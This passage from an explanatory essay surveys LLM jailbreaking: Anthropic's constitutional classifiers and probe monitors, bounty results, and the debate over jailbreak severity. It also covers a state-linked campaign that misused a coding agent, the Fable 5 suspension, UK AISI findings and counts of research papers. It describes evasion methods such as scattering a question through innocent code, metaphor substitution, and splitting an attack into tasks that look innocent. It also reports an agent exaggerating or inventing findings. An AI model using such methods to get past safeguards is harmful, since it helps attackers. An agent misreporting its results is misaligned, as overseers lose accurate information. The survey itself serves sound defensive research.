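Academic researchers described a related shift in the abstract for *Jailbreaking LLMs and Agentic Systems*, a 2025 tutorial at the machine learning conference ICML. They wrote that early jailbreaks had sought copyrighted or illegal material, that newer ones tried to make agents violate users' privacy or make robots do physical harm, and that future ones might try to get a model to copy itself or seek power.

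### Constitutional Classifiers

In October 2024 Anthropic described its plans for ASL-3, which were to vary safeguards by type of customer, filter conversations in real time, review them more thoroughly afterwards, and respond quickly to new jailbreaks. The filters are the best-documented part. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) designed those in *Constitutional Classifiers* to stop universal jailbreaks in particular, because building a weapon requires reliable answers to many questions.

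They illustrate this with a simple model of a project that has several steps. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step, and the steps are independent. Then:

chance of detailed answers for all n steps = 0.6ⁿ

The chance is about 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. The real advantage is smaller if the attacker already knows some of the steps or can look them up elsewhere. But the calculation explains why the researchers would accept a filter that sometimes lets an answer through, as long as no single method works nearly every time.

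The filters learn from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow the model to explain high-school chemistry but not to help somebody acquire or purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each category. The researchers then translate these examples, reword them and disguise them with known jailbreaks, and they have another model invent new attacks. They also add plenty of harmless text to reduce false alarms. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

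Sharma and colleagues used this material to train two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the model stops generating the answer. The user may already have seen the beginning, so the classifier has to detect harm early.

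### Two versions, two sets of results

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through a bounty program, and about 183 actively participated. They had to get the prototype to answer ten questions about weapons, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions, but nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained more than five answers, and the best attacker got six across all their reports.

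That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat website, too much for any company to sell it. Sharma and colleagues then built a second version with a longer list of permitted topics, classifiers that needed less compute, and new thresholds. They ran automated tests using jailbreaks about chemical weapons, including some of kinds it had not seen in training. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with only safety training and under 5% of the time with the classifiers added. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

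People spent the 3,000 hours attacking a system that refused too much. The low refusal rate belongs to a different, practical system, which had been tested only against a prepared set of attacks.

Some of the best attacks on the prototype exploited the grading more than they evaded the filters. Attackers reworded a question until it sounded harmless, or got very long answers that scored points because they included so much material. In one report, an apparent universal jailbreak came from a fault in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

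In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a model guarded by such classifiers. It reported that four participants got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

### How the filters failed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general weaknesses that later testers found. An attacker could hide a forbidden question from the input classifier by scattering its pieces through a long, innocent text, such as computer code, and having the model reassemble them. An attacker could also get the model to answer in metaphors or with harmless names in place of the chemicals. The output classifier did not have access to the user's prompt, so it could not identify what the substitutes stood for.

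These disguises made the model's answers worse. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues were not reassured, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find a third that weakens the model's answers less.

Their main remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. Used alone, it cost about 50% more than the two older filters. To save money, they first put a small classifier in front of it, so that only the suspicious tenth or so of the traffic reached the more expensive one. In the final version, they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. A probe uses the activations, the numbers the guarded model computes anyway while it reads and writes:

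score at token t = w · aₜ + b

Here aₜ is the list of activations at that token, and w and b are weights learned in training. Multiplying two lists takes very little computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with eight billion for a small separate classifier.

Training the probe is less simple, because each label covers a whole conversation. Imagine two conversations with the same harmless opening, only one of which later turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening toward 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each token a weight that depends on zₜ, the probe's score averaged over the last few tokens:

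weight of token t = exp(zₜ) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

A token with a score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3. The probe is therefore penalized very little for treating the opening of a harmful conversation as harmless, but heavily for a confident alarm in a harmless one. This weighting suits a filter that cuts off the answer at the first alarm.

When the probe flags an exchange, a larger classifier also evaluates it, and the system averages their scores with roughly equal weight. This works better than combining two ordinary classifiers because the probe tends to make different mistakes from the classifier.

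The table compares the versions. An attack is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an undefended model, and universal if it got the model to answer all eight. Computing use is relative to the older filters.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Universal attacks | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
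| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | None in the bounty program, some by outside experts | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | None | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The lower cost is the best-supported result. If the older filters cost about as much as the 2025 version, the new system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. Its refusal rate is also low, but the older filters had already achieved most of the drop from 0.38%, with a rate of only 0.073% in this comparison.

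The gain in security is less certain. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk attack. At the rate for the older filters, they would have found about 3.7 in the same number of attempts. Even at that older rate, they would have a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming attacks turn up independently, so the final system may be no harder to break. The questions and rewards also changed between tests. Experts working outside the bounty program, with automated tools and a lot of effort, also found universal jailbreaks that the bounty hunters had missed (third row of the table).

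All these results come from Anthropic's own staff, but they are stronger evidence than most published defenses have, because people tried for months to break the actual systems and the researchers reported the successful attacks. The filters also seem to have helped much more than safety training. On a sample of prompts from the 2025 bounty program, safety training reduced the attack success rate only from about 16% to 14%, while adding both filters reduced it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low partly because attackers had altered the questions so much that even an unprotected model gave few harmful answers.

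### The commoner harms

Anthropic trained the tested filters on rules about weapons, so they don't protect someone whom a chatbot encourages to hurt themselves. Mostly the older defenses would have to stop a jailbreak aimed at harassment or self-harm advice. One objection to the new rationale is that it directs the best work toward disasters that have not happened and away from harms that OpenAI had already listed in 2023.

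Definitions of catastrophic misuse can leave out harms that happen to one person at a time. Anthropic's 2023 policy counts events on the scale of thousands of deaths, so a thousand separate suicides would not seem to qualify, even if a model had contributed to all of them. Measuring universal jailbreaks has a similar effect. Someone building a weapon needs many detailed answers, but a single bad answer can harm a person in crisis, and a filter that stops every universal jailbreak could still let that answer through.

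Anthropic replied in the policy that it meant these commitments for the most extreme risks, and that they would complement its work on misinformation, bias and toxicity. A more general reply is that more severe harms deserve more effort. If, to use invented numbers, a model creates a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, and halving the chance would save an expected 50 lives a year. A rare disaster can therefore deserve more effort than a common harm that kills fewer people. However, the argument depends heavily on the 1%, and nobody knows the real figure.

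Rules about weapons are also easier to write. Few people need instructions for purifying a restricted chemical, but the same sentence about suicide might come from a novelist, a worried parent or someone asking for help. OpenAI noted in the GPT-4 system card that classifiers can mislabel innocent text, such as a harmless love story flagged as unsafe because its characters are queer. A self-harm filter as strict as the 2025 prototype would turn away many of the people it was supposed to protect.

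This is a good reason to write different rules for the more common harms, and perhaps to have the model offer help instead of giving no answer, but it doesn't justify relying on safety training alone for them. Sharma and colleagues designed their method so that developers could change the rules, and Cunningham and colleagues have since eliminated most of the computation it required, so computation is no longer a strong reason to limit the method to weapons.

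## Whether jailbreaking is a genuine security problem

By 2026, AI companies were treating some jailbreaks as possible steps toward mass casualties, but people still disagreed about whether jailbreaks were a security problem at all. Skeptics see a jailbreak as a user breaking a company's content rules, while many security specialists see it as unauthorized access to a dangerous tool. Jailbreaks are also worth studying for scientific reasons because they show how a model behaves at its worst, whether or not anybody gets hurt.

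### The skeptics' case

In an ordinary break-in, the attacker gets at somebody else's data or machine, whereas a jailbreaker usually gets some text on their own screen and may have broken only the company's content policy. In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a more thorough version of this argument, *AI safety is not a model property*, in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that whether a request is harmful usually depends on information the model doesn't have. A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. The danger is in the linked page, which the attacker never has to include in the request. To be sure of refusing phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Somebody spreading disinformation can likewise have a model summarize true news stories and add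 the misleading context later.

They make a similar point about biological weapons. Information about pathogens is already on the internet, and the hard parts are getting the materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most questions someone would ask along the way are about ordinary bioengineering.

None of these attackers needs a jailbreak, so a model that nobody could jailbreak would still help them. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defenses where attacks reach their targets, using tools such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They would also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. They accept a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful in any context. They still want testers to use red-teaming for early warning of what attackers will soon be able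 to do.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Companies have since added filters, identity checks and account monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves thought that a company could recognize misuse more easily from an account's whole history than from a single request. Their argument is a strong reason not to rely on a model's refusals, but a weaker reason not to worry about jailbreaks that also get past all these other safeguards.

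### Safeguards that control access

The argument that jailbreaking harms only a content policy is weaker for the models of 2026 than for ChatGPT in 2022. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and both use the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer and was for a small group of trusted partners doing defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic says Mythos is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If so, a universal jailbreak of Fable could give anyone the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

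Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares jailbreaking to exploiting a software vulnerability. CVSS is the standard system for scoring the severity of such vulnerabilities. On this view, nobody will ever fully solve jailbreaking, so companies should rank jailbreaks by severity and fix the worst first.

Models may also offer more than information that people could look up. SecureBio's biologists say in the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that OpenAI's model gave experts meaningful help with tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses, though people still had to supply judgment and perspective. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds around the model, its answers occasionally included potentially hazardous material, such as an analysis of how viral mutations might affect the potential for a pandemic. Only a few specialists made this assessment, and they had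 no comparison group, but they judged the quality of the help as well as whether the model refused.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) names three cyberattacks that the company considers potentially catastrophic: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar theft from international banks. According to the card, attackers currently lack the skills, money or equipment for such attacks, and GPT-5.6 doesn't necessarily change this for well-protected targets. OpenAI also wants to prevent small, moderately skilled groups from attacking large numbers of poorly protected targets.

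OpenAI worries mainly about universal jailbreaks, because serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. It argues that needing a separate jailbreak for each exchange raises the attacker's costs exponentially. That is true only if a failure sends the attacker back to the beginning. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, each step needs its own jailbreak, and each try works half the time. The average number of tries is:

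if the attacker keeps the progress made so far: 20 / 0.5 = 40

if every failure means starting again: 2²¹ − 2, or about 2.1 million

If a filter blocks only one message, the attacker can try again. Closing the account makes that harder, especially if it is hard to open another. OpenAI's relative lack of concern about narrow jailbreaks therefore depends on how well it monitors accounts. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, by contrast, calls even limited jailbreaks dangerous when they target high-risk subjects.

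### Jailbreaks as evidence about worst cases

Researchers who study jailbreaks for scientific reasons can agree with the skeptics about how much harm they cause. The picture of a cat that a classifier labeled as guacamole endangered nobody, but it taught researchers something about classifiers. An attacker searches for the requests a model handles worst, while ordinary tests cover only the requests that somebody thought to include.

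In testing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 processor-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It then tried the best one on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the family, using a set of cybersecurity tasks called CyberGym. Jailbreaks often make a model less competent, but this one had almost no such effect. With the filters' blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The attack succeeded 10.0% of the time in OpenAI's first round of internal testing, and the rate fell to zero after the company strengthened the safeguards.

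The zero applies only to that attack, so it does not show that OpenAI had found or fixed the worst case. Finding another jailbreak also teaches researchers less than it did in 2022. As Narayanan and Kapoor say, somebody can always misuse a model. It is more useful to know how much work a jailbreak took, how much it unlocked, and whether the fix stops related attacks.

### A biology trial and an espionage campaign

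The skeptics' best experimental evidence is a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They had 153 novices attempt laboratory biology, some with language models from mid-2025 and the rest with only the internet. In the group with the models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group. This supports the claim that the difficulty of practical laboratory work holds amateurs back more than a lack of information does.

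Those percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the difference between them is very uncertain. A rough 95% range for the true difference runs from 9 percentage points in favor of the internet group to 6 in favor of the group with models. The trial therefore can't rule out that the models nearly doubled the success rate. It didn't test models released in 2026, and because the participants were novices, it didn't measure the help that SecureBio's experts described. It also compared having a model with not having one, so it didn't measure what a jailbreak adds for somebody who already has the guarded version.

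The best-known evidence that jailbreaking is a genuine security problem is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The company said that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organizations and had broken into a few. The agent reportedly did most of the work. To get the agent to carry out the attacks, the group split the operation into tasks that looked innocent and claimed to be doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic also said that the agent sometimes exaggerated its findings or made them up.

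Some security researchers doubted the account. They complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let others check it, and they questioned how independently the agent had worked. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, since it sells the model and argues that defenders need such models.

If the account is broadly right, the campaign is the kind of real case that Willison had not found in 2024. It also supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because each task could look legitimate when the model had no information about who was asking or why. Anthropic says it detected the campaign by noticing suspicious activity and then banned the accounts. The jailbreak mattered, but the safeguard that eventually worked was monitoring that went beyond individual requests.

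### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A jailbreak led the US government to restrict Fable 5 three days after its public release. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, citing an unspecified "national security threat".

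The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

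Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the government's concern, so the government's side comes mainly from unnamed people who spoke to Axios. One official said the administration did not consider other companies' models national security threats because none exceeded the standard set by Mythos. The official said any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration first, so that the government could strengthen its own defenses. A person familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the finding as isolated instead of fixing the problem or pausing access. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times in advance and nobody had objected.

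An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic about the finding first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with officials about advanced models in general. The Miami Herald (2026) wrote that Amazon's engineers gave their report to the Commerce Department on June 12, the day after the calls that Axios describes. It is therefore unclear how much time Anthropic had to respond before the government became involved.

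Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow. In its statement on the day of the order, it said the method essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It described the flaws as minor and already known. It later tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Eight models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion.

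Anthropic's evidence that the finding added little danger is fairly strong, though the company ran the comparison itself. Its description of the finding as routine defensive work is less convincing. The June 12 statement mentioned only the discovery of flaws, while the company's June 30 account also mentioned exploit code. Anthropic's July list of what Fable's filters should block includes automatic exploit generation. So the method apparently got Fable to produce something its safeguards were meant to prevent, even if people could easily have got it elsewhere.

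Anthropic said such gaps were not alarming because Fable's filters had a "safety margin". It had set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would slip through. A minor jailbreak gets some requests in this margin past the filters, but not the dangerous ones. The margin is a sensible design, but it means outsiders can't tell from a successful bypass alone how close an attacker has come to anything dangerous.

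Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time and passed the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older model. According to Anthropic, government testers examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. The government allowed a group of US organizations to use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable became available again to users worldwide on July 1.

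The new filter also blocked more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging, though Anthropic's announcement doesn't give a number. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that users had already found the model too restrictive at its first release. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted something close to this. A filter that cannot distinguish defenders from attackers has to block some defenders, and this one did so to prevent help that weaker models still offered.

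The episode shows that the government was willing to treat a jailbreak as a national security issue, but it is poor evidence that this jailbreak was dangerous. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad, and the Pentagon had named the company a supply-chain risk shortly before. The official's comments also suggest that the government was worried less about the flaws Fable had found than about what a better jailbreak might unlock. That worry is reasonable for a model as capable as Mythos, but it would apply to every such model, since Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible.

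### The jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.6 on July 9, eight days after Fable's return. It reports that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits. The testers often needed only hours to find one. The jailbreaks did not appear to make the model less capable on public tests of offensive hacking. OpenAI worked to block each reported method before release, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

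UK AISI had earlier found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 as well, according to The Decoder. Yet the government issued no order like the one for Fable against either model. This would make little sense if it had based its decision only on the jailbreaks, because UK AISI's methods unlocked a wide range of harmful work, while Amazon's, by Anthropic's account, unlocked almost nothing new.

Several factors may explain this. UK AISI's testers had help that a criminal would not have. They could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the private reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and immediate feedback on what the filters had flagged. This help probably explains much of the difference from FAR.AI's tests, which GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood. UK AISI also reported its findings to OpenAI while the company was still changing the safeguards, whereas Fable was already on the market.

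The models were probably different too. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 had failed to carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets by itself, and the official quoted by Axios had put Mythos in a category of its own. But the official spoke in June, before OpenAI published these results, and was not commenting on GPT-5.6. OpenAI also faced some government pressure, as WIRED reports that the White House asked both companies to delay recent releases.

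The contrast makes it hard to judge a jailbreak by the official response to it, since in July the better-documented problem was the one that brought no export order. UK AISI's work also supports the scientific case for attacking models, because its experts found weaknesses in a few hours that OpenAI's very large automated search had not eliminated.

### Rating a jailbreak by what it adds

After the Fable dispute, Anthropic called for a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The framework gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease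 of discovery measure how likely someone is to use the jailbreak.

Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to find flaws in one hospital's software that no other available tool can find. The jailbreak works as well as removing the model's safeguards would, but only on that software, and an expert has to guide the model throughout. The instructions for the jailbreak are on a public forum.

| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means | Imagined case |
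|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Roughly the abilities of the same model without safeguards | 3 |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign | 0 |
| Ease of deployment | Needs a highly knowledgeable person to steer it | A novice can use it to automate an attack with little effort | 0 |
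| Ease of discovery | Takes a great deal of money, special access or special equipment | Anybody can look it up | 3 |

The scores add up to 6 out of 12. The framework turns the combined result into a rating from low to critical, but capability gain counts most and limits how low or high the rating can go. The hospital jailbreak should therefore not be rated low merely because it is narrow and hard to use.

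Now suppose another company releases an unguarded model that finds the same flaws. Capability gain falls to 0, and the jailbreak no longer matters under the framework, even though neither the instructions nor the guarded model has changed. The Forum says that such a jailbreak can still be harmful, and that companies should deal with it through their usual policies and security ratings.

The scheme favors the security view, because it ranks jailbreaks by how much they help an attacker. But its most important score is very close to the marginal risk that Narayanan and Kapoor recommended, so it also tests, as skeptics wanted, whether the help is available elsewhere. The scheme serves the scientific view least, because a new method that revealed a basic weakness in every company's filters could score zero for capability gain if researchers had demonstrated it only on tasks that weaker models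 already perform.

Rating a jailbreak by how much it gives an attacker beyond what other tools offer helps decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it is a poor measure of public safety. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that the security of the whole industry depends heavily on the weakest advanced models an attacker can reach. If one company releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of its competitors' models may get lower ratings even though attackers have gained a new option.

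Anthropic had published a similar draft in July, with the same four measures under slightly different names. Under that draft, a jailbreak that adds no capability automatically gets the lowest rating. Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell then would have been serious, but one that does so today adds no capability because every scanner detects the flaw. Tom's Hardware found the two schemes strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's.

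Based on Anthropic's own test results, Amazon's method would score at or near zero for capability gain, so either scheme would probably support Anthropic's side of the dispute. That is a good reason to have someone other than the developer do the scoring, though it doesn't make the measure wrong. The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the ratings before then. The framework also covers only cybersecurity, as Kumari notes in *Explained*, so it can't be used to rate a jailbreak that gets help with a pathogen.

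## How much jailbreak research there is and where it is published

Researchers have written hundreds of papers about jailbreaks. The most detailed count shows that jailbreaking dominates research on attacking language models. It doesn't show that this work replaced research on altered images, and a long-running list of papers on adversarial examples was still growing quickly in 2026.

### Jailbreaks among attacks on language models

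In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 932 papers from the preprint site arXiv, dated from early 2023 to early 2026. The papers came from a database run by Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing language models. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to list every named attack in each paper, leaving out attacks on a model's training, such as poisoning, and attacks on systems other than language models. After merging different names for the same attack, they had 2,521 distinct attacks from 863 papers. The other 69 papers contained no attacks that qualified.

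Jailbreaking attacks appear in 712 papers and prompt injection in 192, and some papers count toward both totals. The next most common category, attacks that extract private information such as hidden instructions, appears in 55. The 712 include every paper that discusses a jailbreak, even if jailbreaking is not its main subject. The jailbreaking category also includes 36 types of attack that abuse an agent's tools or permissions or produce malicious code, some of which other researchers might classify as attacks on agents.

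GCG, the suffix attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, appears in 376 papers, more than any other attack. AutoDAN appears in 259. The table shows how the papers are spread over time.

| Period | Papers with at least one attack | Attacks mentioned | Share of mentions that the paper claims as its own new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | 3 | 21 | 52% |
| July–December 2023 | 42 | 253 | 27% |
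| January–June 2024 | 74 | 528 | 19% |
| July–December 2024 | 120 | 969 | 15% |
| January–June 2025 | 183 | 1,397 | 17% |
| July–December 2025 | 182 | 1,446 | 18% |
| January–June 2026 | 259 | 1,752 | 20% |

The last row covers little more than three months, because Iyer and colleagues last consulted the database on April 10, 2026. Output therefore seems to have jumped in 2026 after a flat year, but the jump may partly reflect how Promptfoo collects papers. Its *Language Model Security Database* had 959 entries on July 21, only 27 more than the number of papers in the study, and research is very unlikely to have slowed that much after April.

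The database also misses most of the literature. Iyer and colleagues checked it against a separate survey, which cited 26 attack papers that belong in the database, and found only eight of them there. If that share held generally, researchers would have written about 3,000 such papers, though with a sample of 26 the true number could easily be 1,900 or 5,600. The survey was about agents, so the database may be missing more papers on agents than on jailbreaks, which would exaggerate jailbreaking's lead. Iyer and colleagues reply that every technique in the 18 missing papers appears somewhere in their collection, because other papers cite it, but this supports only their list of techniques and not their counts of papers.

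### A falling share of a growing total

Iyer and colleagues also sorted the attacks by what the attacker wants. An attack counts as bypassing safety training if it succeeds when the model writes something harmful, such as the source code of a virus. It counts as hijacking if it succeeds only when the model does something, such as running the code or calling a tool. Between late 2023 and early 2026, attacks that bypass safety training fell from 92% to 74% of distinct attacks, and hijacking rose from 5% to 16%. The number of attacks grew in both groups, so researchers were still interested in jailbreaks but had started to study agents as well.

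The trend is probably real. When Iyer and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 sort 200 of the attacks again, it agreed with Gemini about the attacker's goal 94.5% of the time, and only 3% of the sample moved between bypassing and hijacking. Errors of that size could not easily produce an 18-point fall. However, in 13 papers that a specialist read, Gemini found 76 of 85 attacks, and all nine it missed were lesser-known.

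### No sign that image research collapsed

The database leaves out image classifiers, so it cannot show whether jailbreaks replaced altered images. It does include altered images that jailbreak chat models. Iyer and colleagues list 126 distinct attacks under that heading, which suggests that some image research continued with a new target.

Nicholas Carlini's list of adversarial-example papers is a better source for comparison. On a page last updated in November 2019, Carlini (2018) put the total at more than 1,000. The list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at Waseda has continued the list with a classifier trained on Carlini's choices. By September 1, 2026, the group had added 2,806 papers in less than a year, or about 240 a month, compared with an average of about 180 a month on Carlini's list from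 late 2019 to September 2025.

The two rates are not strictly comparable. The classifier includes any paper it rates at 40% or higher, which may be looser than Carlini's own judgment, and a six-year average can hide a peak. Besides work on images, the list includes papers on malware detectors, poisoning, prompt injection and some jailbreaks. But most of the list is not about jailbreaks. Of the 226 papers for August 2026, the classifier rated 40 at 90% or higher, and none of those 40 has "jailbreak" in its title. Most are about altered images, object detectors, network security and similar subjects that were already familiar in 2020. Even if there were about 3,000 attack papers on language models over three years, the continued list gained nearly that many papers in one year.

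Two smaller reviews, by contrast, show signs of decline. In the dataset behind *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing the risk of attacks on machine learning, research on computer vision rises from 2017 and peaks in 2021. If that peak is real, the decline started before ChatGPT and must have had another cause. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) covers attacks on models that use tables of data, such as bank records. It suggests that growing interest in large general-purpose models may have contributed to a relative decline in research on these attacks, but it is based on only 53 publications.

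No published count appears to track both image attacks and jailbreaks over the same years with the same method. For now, the claim that jailbreaking displaced image research rests on what well-known researchers chose to work on, and the available counts do not support it.

### Everyone was writing about language models

Jailbreak research would have grown to some extent even without any special interest in jailbreaks, because language models were becoming a large part of computer science research. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to identify papers related to language models from the titles and abstracts of 168,331 papers at 77 leading conferences. It found 503 in 2019, 2,027 in 2022, 3,854 in 2023 and 7,109 in 2024. By 2024 they made up more than 60% of papers at the main language conferences and around 20% at the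 main machine-learning conferences, and their share at computer-vision conferences was rising.

The two datasets overlap in 2023 and 2024. Between those years, papers on language models grew by a factor of 1.8, while the attack papers that Iyer and colleagues counted rose from 45 to 194, a factor of 4.3. If attack papers had grown only as fast as language-model papers, there would have been about 83 in 2024. Attacks therefore roughly doubled as a share of language-model research. This estimate is rough because the 2023 count is small and conference papers usually come out months after the preprints.

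### Three kinds of conference

Jailbreak papers appear at machine-learning, language and security conferences, which used to cover fairly separate subjects. Among the machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS accepted the study by Wei and colleagues on why safety training fails, ICLR accepted AutoDAN and ICML accepted HarmBench. The language conference EMNLP published a paper on a worldwide prompt-hacking contest in 2023. Security conferences soon followed. NDSS published a paper on an automated attack on commercial chatbots in 2024, and USENIX Security accepted papers on a tool for generating jailbreaks that year and on a conversational jailbreak in 2025. SaTML, a newer conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, published PAIR in 2025, about a year and a half after the preprint.

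Older workshops kept their names but changed their subject. The organizers of TSRML 2022, a workshop on trustworthy machine learning, listed as related events *Adversarial Machine Learning in Computer Vision* from 2020 and a 2021 successor about real-world vision systems. In July 2022, AdvML-Frontiers' *New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* described the field as tricking models with deceptive inputs, and proposed using them to improve robustness, fairness and explanations. For its third meeting, in December 2024, AdvML-Frontiers announced a "new era" and organized the program around large models that handle both pictures and text. NeurIPS's *3rd Workshop on New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning (AdvML-Frontiers)* lists Eric Wong, who had worked on both adversarial training and PAIR, among the organizers. The CVPR 2025 AdvML workshop asked for papers on the robustness of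 large general-purpose models but still welcomed papers on ordinary attacks against vision systems.

Research on images also brought jailbreaking to these meetings. A 2023 ICML workshop included a talk on altered images that jailbreak language models, a subject that image researchers could study without learning to attack text.

Two years later the same conference held a tutorial devoted to jailbreaking, which suggests that many researchers wanted to start working on it. The ICML abstract said the tutorial would cover open-source code for the leading methods. It credited research on attacks and defenses with making models safer, and cited OpenAI's o-series and Anthropic's Claude 3 as significantly robust, but called the foundations of the subject "still at their infancy".

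### What each community publishes

Security venues publish more attacks relative to defenses than AI venues do. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the works cited by 16 review papers on AI security and privacy into 644 attacks and 518 defenses. Security venues had published 189 of the attacks and 90 of the defenses, a ratio of 2.1 to 1, while AI venues had published 332 and 297, a ratio of 1.1 to 1. The table gives the ratio of attacks to defenses at individual conferences.

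| Community | Attack papers per defense paper |
|---|---|
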